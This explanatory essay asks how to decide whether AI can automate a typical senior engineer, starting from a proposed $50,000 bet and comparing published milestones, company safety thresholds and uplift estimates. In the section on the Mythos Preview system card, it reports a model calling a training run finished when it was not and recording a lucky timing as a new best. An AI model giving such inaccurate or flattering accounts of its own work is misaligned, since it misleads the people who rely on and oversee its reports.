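# How to Judge Whether AI Can Automate a Senior Engineer

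## The claim and why it is hard to check

AI systems already write a good deal of the world's software. Well-informed people disagree about whether AI could take over the whole job of an experienced engineer, and by what year, and they have no agreed way to find out who was right. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety and security group, offered a bet on the question to Vasco Grilo on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Grilo would pay him $50,000 immediately. If AI could not automate a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031, Greenblatt would pay back $75,000. Otherwise he would keep the money.

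The exchange began in the comments on Joe Carlsmith's essay *The stakes of AI moral status*, published on 21 May 2025. Greenblatt had suggested that AI might bring extremely fast economic growth, with a median guess of about 2035 for growth above 20% a year if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Grilo, a sceptic about such forecasts, replied with his standing invitation to bet up to $10,000 against them. He posted it on 24 May, judging by the links listed under his earlier wager, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Greenblatt made his counter-offer that day or later. He counted five and a half years to the deadline, which is consistent with mid-2025.

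Greenblatt specified that the engineer should be typical of AI development, or of some other moderately important sector where the work does not depend on looking at images or screens. The AI would have to do the job as it was in 2025, because as AI takes over parts of the work, engineers shift to whatever it still does badly, and "the engineer's job" could come to mean only the part that AI cannot do. He allowed two kinds of proof: "credible reports" of what was happening inside AI companies (inside reports) and tests of systems that the companies had released (outside tests).

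### What the price implied

Greenblatt calculated the $75,000 by adding 20% to the $50,000 stake and then 4.5% annual interest for five and a half years: $50,000 × 1.2 × 1.045^5.5. That comes to about $76,400, which he rounded down. Five and a half years from mid-2025 ends around New Year 2031, so "by 2031" meant by the start of that year.

Discounted at the same 4.5%, the $75,000 was worth about $59,000 in 2025. Grilo would have been handing over $50,000 for a chance at $59,000, so on average he would gain only if he put the probability of no automation above 50/59, or roughly 85%. More generally, if p is that probability and r is the yearly return he could get elsewhere, the bet pays when

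p × 75,000 > 50,000 × (1 + r)^5.5

and the answer depends heavily on r.

| Yearly return elsewhere | What $50,000 grows to in 5.5 years | Chance of no automation needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | $63,700 | 85% |
| 5% | $65,400 | 87% |
| 7.65% | $75,000 | 100% |
| 10% | $84,500 | no chance is high enough |

Grilo expected stocks to return around 10% a year over the next five years. If they did, winning the bet would have left him about $9,500 poorer than keeping his money in the market. He put the growth of stocks since 1900 at 5% a year, but in the Colbourn post he gives this as a real return, meaning after inflation. Greenblatt's $75,000 was a fixed sum, so it should be compared with the return before adjusting for inflation, which is about 7.6% a year if inflation is 2.5%. At that rate, the taker would need to be almost certain of winning for the bet to be worth more than stocks.

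There is also the risk that the other side does not pay. The Colbourn wager had the same structure. In 2024 Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn or his heirs owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if they are alive at the end of 2027. When Grilo valued that bet, he counted on 90% of the possible benefit. Applying the same discount to Greenblatt's offer raises the 85% threshold to about 94%.

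At 4.5% interest, the bet favoured Greenblatt if the chance of automation was above about 15%. His own estimate was far higher, so the terms showed only a lower bound on his forecast. In another forum comment, Greenblatt gave about a 50% chance to the full automation of AI research and development within five years, a harder milestone because it requires research judgement as well as engineering. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he nearly doubled his probability of reaching that milestone by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%. In a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, he expected it around 2030 or 2031.

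### Why there was no bet

Grilo declined. The sum was a large fraction of his savings, and he wanted an interest rate higher than 4.5%. Greenblatt had already said that Grilo's $10,000 ceiling might be too small to be worth it.

The more interesting reason is that he half agreed with the claim. He thought AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031, but he doubted that a growth explosion would follow. He guessed that he and Greenblatt would disagree about a stricter version, in which AI automates more than, say, 99% of the work, though he said this might be hard to turn into a question with a definite answer. Greenblatt had the same worry about his own milestone, the engineer. He had chosen it because he wanted a milestone that would arrive before it was too late for people to intervene, but he knew the wording needed more work and was not sure that a bet was worth the time.

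So Grilo's refusal is poor evidence that he thought automation unlikely. The two men disagreed about a threshold somewhere between "largely" and "99%", which neither had written down.

### The words in the claim

An AI *model*, such as GPT-4, is a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that turns an input such as text into an output such as more text. A model on its own only produces output, so to do engineering it needs a *scaffold*, which is software that passes it instructions, stores its notes, and lets it open files, run programs and read the results. A model that works through many such steps to finish a task is an *agent*. Two agents built on the same model can differ a good deal in what they get done if one has better tools or is allowed to run for longer.

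A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, rates the difficulty of its engineering tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them. A model's result is therefore a length of task, called its "time horizon". One of METR's researchers explains the idea in Planned Obsolescence (2026) and admits that her 14 January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative a month later.

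On company career ladders, an *individual contributor* is someone who does technical work and does not manage people. A senior one has the experience to take a loosely stated problem and see it through, which includes settling the design, writing the code or reviewing other people's, finding out why something broke, and talking to the colleagues whose systems the work affects. A *research engineer* does this kind of work on AI, building and running the code for experiments and model training. A typical large task might be writing software to run a finished model efficiently on an unfamiliar kind of chip. In a late 2025 piece for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counted high-level design and meetings, as well as coding, as part of research engineering.

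A company that has trained a new model can have its own engineers use it immediately, but may release it to customers weeks or months later, in a restricted form, or never. In the meantime, only its staff know what the model can do on real work. Greenblatt's two kinds of evidence correspond to the positions of staff and outsiders during this period.

### What the offer left open

If Grilo had accepted, he and Greenblatt would have needed to agree on what counts as the job, which system to judge, and whose judgment to accept.

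The job is the hardest of these to pin down, because AI is so uneven across its parts. In an April 2026 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt put full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at under 30%, yet expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at certain software tasks that take a human years or even decades. A program can easily check those tasks, and they require few new ideas. In a forum discussion of an AI forecast, Greenblatt made a similar distinction between clean tasks that start from nothing and can be scored automatically, and research engineering that is messy and open-ended. If the job is mostly clean tasks, the bet could be decided years early. If companies pay senior engineers to handle the messy work, success on clean tasks is little evidence that AI can do the job. The word "typical" doesn't help much, since an engineer at an AI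 company and one at an insurer have different mixes of the two. The longer the bet runs, the fewer people will still be doing the 2025 version of the job for anyone to compare with AI.

Outsiders can test only the models that companies have released, and the best model at any given moment may not be among them. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt supposed that Anthropic might have a somewhat better model in-house than its public one. Writing for Redwood Research about Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI", he allowed that a company could keep such a system secret, but he expected strong public evidence within a short time, through release or some other disclosure. Even a short delay, though, can change the result of a bet with a deadline.

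Even with a released model, someone has to choose the scaffold, the budget and the amount of human help, and these choices change the score. Greenblatt objects that the low-cost figures in METR's charts of performance against cost come from cutting an agent off early, and says an agent set up for a small budget would probably do better. His offer set no cost limit, so an AI that matched the engineer at twenty times the salary would arguably pass. An AI that needed a human to get it unstuck every day might also pass.

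The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. Suppose in December 2030 a company announces that an unreleased model is doing the work of its senior engineers, while independent testers find that every model they can access falls short. Greenblatt joined the two kinds of evidence with "either … or" in a sentence about AI *not* being able to do the job, so he could say the announcement is enough to show that AI can, while Grilo could say the tests are enough to show that it can't and ask for his $75,000.

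Someone would then have to decide whether the announcement was credible. People inside the company are best placed to know. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, says that full automation of AI research should be relatively easy to judge, at least for employees, but that people relying on public evidence could reach a verdict later if the strongest systems stay in-house. However, employees have a stake in the answer, and Grilo could not check for himself.

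Other people betting on AI have avoided this problem by betting on a published number instead of the question they cared about. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash by the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, partly because those figures are public and can be verified. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025) describes a similar bet, agreed on 19 May, only days before Greenblatt's offer. Grilo pays $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if unemployment in the United States averages more than 8% in 2027, according to the Federal Reserve's economic database, and Manheim pays $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice if it does not.

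That criterion is very firm, but one reader asked what would happen if there were no reliable data by then. Grilo answered that the published figure would count even if it was unreliable. Manheim thought that if the data stopped for political reasons, they should pick an arbiter or call off the bet. Grilo would accept this if they both agreed that the figure had changed significantly. The drawback of such a criterion is that it measures unemployment rather than AI's ability to do engineering. Unemployment could pass 8% in an ordinary recession, or stay low while AI did most of the country's engineering.

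Keeping to the real question also causes problems. In January 2026 a commenter called fergusq, writing under *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, objected to basing bets on a well-known online definition of general AI. A system that was plainly not general might meet every listed condition, so those who expect AI soon would win. Or the definition might be too ambiguous for anyone to declare it met, which favours those who expect it late. Greenblatt's wording could lead to both problems. A company's exaggerated claim could end the bet too early, or a bettor who should have lost could dispute every report until the deadline passed. Greenblatt had named no one to rule on the company's claim or the bettor's objections.

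## What it means to automate a senior engineer

Even a fair and well-informed adjudicator could not have settled Greenblatt's bet from its wording. "Automate a typical senior engineer" leaves open which engineer, which parts of the work, how well, with how much human help, at what cost and speed, and whether the AI must fill one post or every post. Forecasters and AI companies have answered these questions very differently. Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who writes Planned Obsolescence, warns that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

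### Raising and lowering the bar

Definitions differ in which worker they compare AI with. Greenblatt chose a typical senior engineer, while others use a new recruit or the best engineer at the leading company. How hard a definition is to meet depends as much on which tasks count as on which worker is chosen. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) requires an AI that far outpaces a company's best engineer, but only at coding. It leaves out thinking up the experiments and deciding which to run first.

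Shares of tasks can mislead too. If an engineer does 95 one-hour tasks and five hard ten-hour tasks in a month, an AI that does all the small ones has done 95% of the tasks but only about two-thirds of the hours. If the five hard tasks consisted of working out what the other 95 should be, the AI has not taken over the engineer's job. Grilo's stricter version of the claim, "more than 99% of the work", is also ambiguous, because it could refer to tasks or hours.

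No engineer completes every project, so the standard for quality can't be perfection. Lifland and Jurkovic set it at success on 80% of projects that take a human about a month, though they are unsure of the figure. They think a little under 50% would be enough if AI had the same spread of abilities as the human staff. But the abilities of early 2025 AI were much more uneven, and extra time did little to make up for this. They guessed that a system with a 40% success rate in the time a human would need might reach only 45% or 50% with ten times as long.

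Human engineers also get help all the time. They ask what a customer meant, have colleagues review their code, and go to whoever built the thing that broke. Requiring an AI to work without help would hold it to a stricter standard than the person it replaced. It is fairer to compare how much help the AI needs with how much a senior engineer needs, but the minutes people spend helping are a poor measure of that. Telling the AI which of two designs will cause trouble next year takes seconds, yet that judgment may be the main thing the company pays a senior engineer for.

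Cost and speed are easier to measure. A fast agent can make ten attempts in the time a human makes one, which partly makes up for its errors if something cheaper than a senior engineer can pick out the good attempt.

Finally, replacing one person on a team is easier than replacing the whole team. A single AI on a human team works with people who notice mistakes, remember why the system works as it does, and do the work nobody was assigned. A team made up entirely of AIs would have to do all of this itself, and if the agents are copies of one model, they may all miss the same things.

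### What seniority adds

Companies' job ladders tend to distinguish senior engineers from junior ones by how loosely a manager can define a problem for them and how much responsibility they take for the result, much more than by how quickly they write code. Evidence of how AI compares on these points is scarce, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company held back from general release that April, includes some. Anthropic asked 18 people about the model's weaknesses compared with an "L4", its grade for an entry-level researcher or engineer. They named managing week-long ambiguous tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, taste, verification, following instructions, and judging evidence.

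Apart from following instructions, that is close to a description of what a senior engineer is for. The card gives examples from real work:

- A user asked for a tutorial on adapting code optimisations from one kind of AI chip to another. The central argument turned out to be irrelevant, because the model had not checked what the company's production systems used. The user asked twice for fact-checking and still found errors afterwards. In the same session the model reported that a training run had finished, having mistaken the target for the progress so far.
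- Another user asked whether Anthropic's own interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident and contradictory explanations before the user told it to try, which took one request.
- After optimising a program for speed, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many of them on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. Its notes put the stable median at about 7.58.

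In each case the model could do the technical work, but it did not check whether its answer was right before handing it over. Someone else had to check, and at a company with junior engineers, that is a senior engineer's job. Anthropic had several full-time staff working on problems like these for months and did not expect better prompting to solve them.

Models have improved since April, but their abilities remain uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents succeed without help at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models for users.

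Lifland and Jurkovic tried to estimate the gap between well-defined coding tasks and the real job. They started with an AI that can do month-long projects in a small codebase, with clear instructions and unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as it should). Then they made the work more realistic one step at a time, and both estimated how many months of AI progress, at the 2024 rate, each step would need. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates.

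| Added difficulty | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests supplied, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The specialised projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
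| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The second row is the closest to seniority, and its estimates differ by a factor of six. Lifland's 80% range runs from under a month to almost four years. He and Jurkovic had little evidence to work from. They looked at how much worse AI did on one benchmark when it could no longer make several attempts and keep the best. That comparison provides some evidence about the value of feedback but not much about vague goals.

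AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter whose writers doubt that AI will bring mass layoffs, is more pessimistic about this gap. It divides software development into deciding, executing and delivering, and argues that AI is shrinking the executing stage but that better models alone will not automate the other two. If that is right, the second row should not estimate the gap in months of AI progress, because no number of months would be enough. The examples from Anthropic don't settle the question. Failing to check whether a training run has finished looks like a fault that a better model would not have. Not knowing the organisation's priorities could also be a fault of the model, or nobody may have written them down.

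### The published milestones

The best-known milestone comes from AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025. In the accompanying forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic define a *superhuman coder* as an AI system that can do the coding tasks of AI research, in any researcher's area of expertise, 30 times as fast on average as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. A company with 1,000 research engineers could therefore run 30,000 agents with the coding output of 900,000 copies of its best engineer. The definition does not require the judgement to choose good experiments, although Lifland and Jurkovic guess that the first superhuman coder would be at least average at that too.

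The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, later switched to a somewhat weaker milestone, the *Automated Coder*. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One reader objected that no company faces this choice, and that either option would probably ruin a company that wasn't already far past the milestone. He also saw a long stretch between the point where the layoffs would be a catastrophe and the point where a company has already made them because the engineers weren't worth their pay. The group conceded these weaknesses and asked whether he had a better idea, since the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

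Comparing a company's spending on AI with its engineers' salaries, as another reader suggested, would give the wrong answer, although accountants can measure it. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. List prices overstate OpenAI's actual cost, but the sum is already comparable to a very good salary, and OpenAI describes humans in the same report as still central to AI development.

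Even the project's own forecasters disagree about what an AI must be able to do to count as an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guess is that it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human one year, while Lifland's is tasks that take 125 years. Part of the gap comes from how to count the time when many people work on a task in parallel. When Lifland put his figure into Kokotajlo's version of the forecast, the forecast date moved from October 2028 to December 2029.

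Cotra avoids listing tasks altogether. She asks what would happen to an industry's output if all the humans left, or all the AIs. Write P for the rate of progress with both, A for the rate with AIs alone, and H for the rate with humans alone. Her milestones are then:

| Milestone | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | A > 0 | AIs can make some progress by themselves |
| Parity | A > H | Losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the humans |
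| Full automation of AI research and development | A > 0.75P | A company that fired all its technical staff would slow down by less than 25% |
| Supremacy | A > P | Progress would speed up if the humans left |

Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner now only hinders the computer. In farming, A is still zero, because the tractors would sit idle without people. Cotra admits that the 25% is arbitrary. In this 2026 post, she thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, since a company staffed only by agents would get badly stuck within weeks. She added that it will be hard to tell when adequacy arrives, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

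The Automated Coder milestone is roughly parity for the software engineering department, the point at which a company would lose as much progress without its AIs as without its human engineers. Suppose a company makes 100 units of progress with both, 40 with AIs alone and 30 with humans alone. It would rather keep the AIs, so it has passed parity, but it would lose 60% of its progress if it fired the humans. A company could therefore reach the Automated Coder milestone while its senior engineers still did work that no AI could do.

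OpenAI has asked its researchers a milder version of the same question. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. An answer of 100% would mean parity, at least for that team and those three months. But 40% is less than two-fifths of the way there, because a manager would give up the least useful people first, and the last few would be far harder to give up.

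AI companies write such definitions because their safety policies require stronger precautions once AI can do AI research. In October 2024, Anthropic set the threshold at an AI that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically speed up AI development. In March 2025 it split this into two thresholds. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its latest model had not reached the entry-level threshold, but said that this was becoming hard to establish with confidence and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

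Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), models reach the threshold if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. They also reach it if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Progress that holds steady because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere would not count. Anthropic says in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

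It isn't quite fair to accuse Anthropic of moving the goalposts, even though it raised its threshold from one junior to the whole research staff just as AI came close to doing the junior's job. According to the Mythos Preview system card, the threshold closest in spirit to the entry-level one now concerns AI that a company relies on so heavily that sabotage by the AI could do serious damage, and Anthropic believes several of its past models already meet it. Anthropic also still asks its staff about the entry-level job. In the April survey, one of 18 people thought Mythos Preview was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others gave it even odds of becoming one after three months' work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with them, as had happened with the previous model. So even the staff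 of one company may not agree on what "drop-in replacement" means until they discuss it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. High measures how much a model helps researchers, so meeting it doesn't show that the model can replace one. GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold in November 2026, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A critical post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*,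 objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation of improvement or given a number for "several months". It proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as evaluated by an independent body. That threshold would be much easier to check, though it would reveal little about how well a model handles vaguely defined work.

One threshold in Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework falls between automating a single job and automating the whole staff. An AI meets it if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

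Some writers consider AI that can do more than engineering. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* is about systems that could handle the whole cycle of AI development, including choosing research questions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. A system that met either definition could presumably do the research engineer's job in Greenblatt's claim, but a system that could do that job might still be bad at choosing what to research.

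### Five hard cases

Definitions that sound alike can give opposite answers in awkward cases. The table applies six definitions to five situations that could easily arise before 2031. For Anthropic's current threshold, the table uses only the part about substituting for staff.

| Situation | Greenblatt's offer | Superhuman coder | Automated Coder | Cotra's 25% test | Anthropic, entry-level | Anthropic, all research staff |
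|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does 95% of the tasks, but a senior engineer must specify them | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Probably yes | No |
| AI finishes huge projects that tests can check, but fails at vague week-long ones | No | No | Unclear | Probably no | No | No |
| AI does all the work of 2025, and the company keeps every engineer in a new job that it needs done | Yes | Yes, if fast and cheap enough | Probably yes | Probably no | Yes | No |
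| AI does the job at ten times the salary | Arguably yes | No | Probably no | Unclear | Yes | No |
| AI can replace any one engineer, but not a whole team | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |

If a senior engineer still has to specify the tasks, AI is some way from Greenblatt's milestone, because specifying tasks was part of the senior job in 2025, whereas a junior engineer usually works from someone else's specification. Whether AI counts as a superhuman coder depends largely on how detailed the specification is. Lifland and Jurkovic leave the choice of experiments to humans but expect the AI to cope with a vague description of what to build. It is unclear whether AI that needs specifications would qualify as an Automated Coder, because a company that laid off its software engineers would still have researchers, who might write them.

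Huge checkable projects are the case most likely to cause a real dispute, since Greenblatt expected AI to manage some of them by the end of 2026. Fortune (2026) mentions a senior Google engineer who said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had re-created a year's worth of work in an hour. But someone who asks for a re-creation already knows what the result should look like, and finding that out may have taken a good part of the year. Anthropic had the same difficulty with Mythos Preview, which did so well on every task definite enough for a formal test that the company found it hard to show outsiders why it still thought the model fell short of its engineers. A company might even prefer an AI that can complete huge checkable projects to its human software engineers, because those projects are worth so much. The AI would then meet the Automated Coder definition even though it could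 not be trusted to work on a vague request for a week.

If a company's engineers all stay on in a new job, whether AI has automated them depends on whether the definition refers to their old work or to the people. AI has taken over the whole of the 2025 job, so it should meet Greenblatt's definition. But it fails Cotra's test if the engineers' new work accounts for more than a quarter of the company's progress. Counting engineers would not settle the question, because the company employs as many as before.

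An AI that costs ten times an engineer's salary for the same work falls far short of the definition of a superhuman coder. Under that definition, 5% of a company's computing budget buys the work of 900 engineers for every one on the staff. If each engineer's worth of work cost ten salaries, the whole computing budget would have to be 180,000 times the engineering payroll. Anthropic's factor of five also rules out such an AI. Cotra set no price, but if a company replaced its engineers with this AI, the salaries saved would cover only a tenth of the AI's cost. The company would probably have to take the rest from its computing budget for experiments, which would slow its progress. Spending this much on AI per employee has some precedent. In October 2026, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most each used at least $23,000 of it a day at list prices, or nearly $6 million a year. Presumably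 they get far more than one engineer's work for that money. A cost limit should therefore apply to a given amount of work, not to each agent or employee.

The definitions differ most clearly on the last case. Greenblatt wrote of "a typical" engineer, so an AI that could replace any one engineer would qualify, even if a company that replaced all its engineers would fail. Winning the bet would therefore not show that AI companies could run without engineers.

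Both "no" answers in Greenblatt's column come from vaguely specified work. Cost and headcount could be settled in a sentence each, but it takes much more thought to decide how much a human can specify before the AI is no longer doing a senior engineer's job.

### Freezing the job in 2025

Greenblatt defined the job as it was in 2025 so that the definition could not shrink to whatever AI still did badly. The programmer's job has changed in this way before. Willison (2026) quotes D. Richard Hipp, who created the SQLite database, on the people who once wrote COBOL programs to search large sets of data. Later, the SQL language let people write a short description of the data they wanted, and the software worked out how to find it. Hipp says the programmers did not disappear, but their job changed a little.

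Someone who had bet beforehand that machines would take over COBOL programmers' query-writing deserved to win. But unless the bet had frozen the definition of the job, the other side could have refused to pay for decades by pointing to the programmers still employed. Job titles are no better a guide than employment numbers. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, thought the title of software engineer could be gone by the end of 2026, according to Fortune, but a company could drop the title without laying anyone off, or keep it for people who never write code.

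AI companies also use fixed baselines from the past. OpenAI compares its researchers with how they worked in 2024, and in February 2026 Anthropic defined its threshold by the pace of AI progress between 2018 and 2024. These baselines are fairly easy to keep because there are records of past models, but a baseline for a job needs people who do the job.

Freezing the definition of the job at 2025 also doesn't make it easier for AI to automate. Senior engineers were already deciding and delivering then, so if those are the parts that resist automation, the frozen definition includes them. It excludes only work that came later, such as supervising a few dozen agents.

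Each month, fewer people do the job as it was done in 2025. In the same April survey period, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more they got done with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and they had to answer largely from memory. By 2030, many senior engineers will never have worked without AI. Researchers could pay some to try, but they would be out of practice and working in a codebase that agents wrote. They would be a poor substitute for the engineers of 2025 and would probably make the AI look better than it is. A bettor who lost could fairly call the comparison worthless.

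Cotra's test avoids this problem because it covers whoever works at the company at the time. But this means that the work being tested changes over time, which Greenblatt wanted to prevent. Engineers move to the work that AI does worst, so the people she imagines firing are always doing the work that the company would miss most. AI could take over everything that engineers did in 2025, and the company might still slow down by half if it fired its current engineers. Her test is the better one for finding out whether AI companies still need people, but it could be years late in showing that AI can do a particular job.

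So a bet like Greenblatt's works better if it defines the job as it was at a fixed date, provided that someone keeps a record of what the job was. Companies already have some of this record for 2025, including their code, the requests engineers worked from, their reviews of one another's work and their reports on what broke. But any of this material that is public may have ended up in the training data of the models being tested. And much of what made an engineer senior, such as talking a colleague out of a bad design over lunch, was never written down.

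## Why speeding up an engineer is different from replacing one

Even if we define the job as it was in 2025, most of the figures that AI companies publish measure uplift or the pace of progress rather than replacement. *Uplift* is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. The *pace of progress* is how fast a company's AI systems get better. *Replacement* means that the AI does the job and the person can leave.

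Replacing engineers, speeding them up, and speeding up AI progress can each happen without the others. An AI that does one engineer's job at the same speed and cost replaces the engineer without making anyone faster. A tool that makes every engineer five times as fast may replace none of them. And a company whose engineers all work twice as fast may improve its models only slightly faster if experiments have to wait for chips. For this reason, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies separately track how much of AI research they have automated and how that automation affects AI progress.

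### The limit on uplift

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation can never save more time than that part took. The same arithmetic, now called Amdahl's law, applies to a working week. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

uplift = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes 40% of an engineer's time. If AI makes coding five times as fast, the engineer becomes 1.47 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the engineer would be only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. To make the engineer four times as fast, AI would have to eliminate 75% of the work, or make 83% of it ten times as fast.

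Replacement corresponds to a very high uplift in the same formula. Removing 90% of an engineer's hours gives an uplift of 10, and removing 99%, the figure in Grilo's stricter version of the claim, gives 100. An engineer with a true uplift of 4 still has a quarter of the old job left and now spends the whole week on that kind of work, so the company needs the engineer as much as before. The uplift also doesn't predict when AI will be able to do the remaining quarter, since AI may have taken over the easy parts first.

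Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but when code takes less time to write, engineers write more of it and use it in place of other work. For example, they might build three versions of a design instead of arguing about which is best. The gain can then be larger than the law allows. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, uses this reasoning to estimate uplift at Anthropic. Staff there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before 2025. If coding used to be half the job, and code were useful only in fixed proportion to everything else, code output could at most have doubled, so code must partly substitute for other work. Under a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas), uplift is then 8 raised to the power of coding's old share of the time, or 8^0.5 = 2.83. Kwa lowers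 this to about 2.5, mainly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

The eightfold figure is the weak point in Kwa's estimate. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has lengthened by a factor in the middle of that range, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. He also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, and he acknowledges that they may be writing more code partly because it has become fun.

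### From faster staff to faster progress

The best-known uplift figure comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked technical staff to compare how much they produced using the model with how much they produced using no AI. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean (an average that suits ratios because a few huge answers distort it less) was about 4. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March poll of 130 people from the company's research teams. The median respondent reported about four times as much output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be "somewhat lower".

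In the smaller survey in the same card, few staff thought the model could replace even a junior colleague. That is consistent with the 4× figure, because the quarter of the work that remains can be the part that requires a researcher.

Anthropic argued that a 4× uplift produces much less than a 4× pace of progress. Researchers need computing power as well as time, because an idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. The company combined the survey result with its own estimates of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, and put the pace below 2×. It said that reaching 2× this way would require an uplift of about 40×. It did not publish the estimates it used.

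In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt disputed both the 4× figure and the conversion. He complained that Anthropic had not disclosed what it asked. On the most demanding reading, 4× means that AI is as valuable to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. On a weaker reading, the tasks people happened to do last week would have taken them four times as long without AI. It could also mean that the company would need four times as many people without AI, but having four times as many people is worth much less than making the existing people four times as fast. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the figure on the demanding reading was about 1.55×, or 1.75× for research engineering alone. If he became convinced that the 4× was real,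 he would shorten his median estimate of the time until an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3.

For the conversion, he assumes that research progress varies as labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so quadrupling labour alone multiplies research progress by about 2.15. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and the other third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. The overall pace is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75×, and doubling the pace would take a labour uplift of 5.3×. He is unsure of the labour exponent and also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With 0.3, doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 21×, which is still only half of what Anthropic's statement requires.

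The two positions are easier to compare if we assume that the pace of progress varies as a constant power of labour, so that pace = uplift^a. For Anthropic, 40^a = 2, so a is about 0.19. For Greenblatt, 4^a = 1.75, so a is about 0.40. Neither published these exponents, which are calculated from the published figures, as is the rest of this table. Greenblatt's own formula is not exactly a constant power. The middle row uses his understanding that the AI Futures Project's model needs an uplift of about 8 to double the pace of progress.

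| Whose figures | Implied exponent | Pace if uplift is 1.55× | Pace if uplift is 4× | Uplift that doubles the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.19 | 1.09× | 1.30× | 40× |
| AI Futures Project | 0.33 | 1.16× | 1.59× | 8× |
| Greenblatt | 0.40 | 1.19× | 1.75× | 5.6× |

If the true uplift in April was near 1.55×, the exponent hardly mattered, because AI was making progress 9% to 19% faster whichever value is used. At 4× it matters a lot. The exponent also determines how close a company would be to replacing its staff when its progress doubles. On Anthropic's figures, progress would double at an uplift of 40×, which under Amdahl's law means that 97.5% of the work has been automated, so the doubling would come at nearly the same time as replacement. On Greenblatt's figures, people would still be doing about a fifth of the work when progress doubled.

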